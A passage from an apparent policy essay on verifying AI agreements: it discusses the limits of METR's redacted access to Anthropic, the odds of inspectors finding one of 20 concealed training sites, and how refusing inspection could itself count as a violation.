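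METR's study of Anthropic shows how much even friendly outsiders depend on the access a company gives them. Anthropic gave METR internal information but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but readers cannot check the withheld evidence. By contrast, other laboratories could check the rise in CFC-11 by sampling the air.

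Much of this disagreement comes down to how small a site inspectors can find. Splitting a training run among many sites makes each one less conspicuous, but it also gives inspectors more chances to find one. The table shows the chance of finding at least one of 20 sites, assuming that each discovery is independent:

| Chance of finding each site | Chance of finding at least one of 20 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 33% |
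| 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 88% |

If inspectors had a 66% chance of finding a single large data centre, splitting it into 20 would help the violator only if the chance of finding each small site were below about 5%. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of that chance for a concealed 6 MW site. The sites might also share a weakness, such as a supplier who talks, or share a disguise that works equally well at all of them. Finding one site would not necessarily expose the rest, but inspectors could trace its chips and network connections.

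Remote signals and on-site inspections can also reinforce each other. A government may refuse to let inspectors into a building that looks suspicious from outside. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could make such a refusal a violation in itself, and that other countries could treat it as a sign of something worse, as they do with nuclear programmes. Inspectors would then need only enough remote evidence to justify asking to go in, rather than proof that the building contained AI chips.
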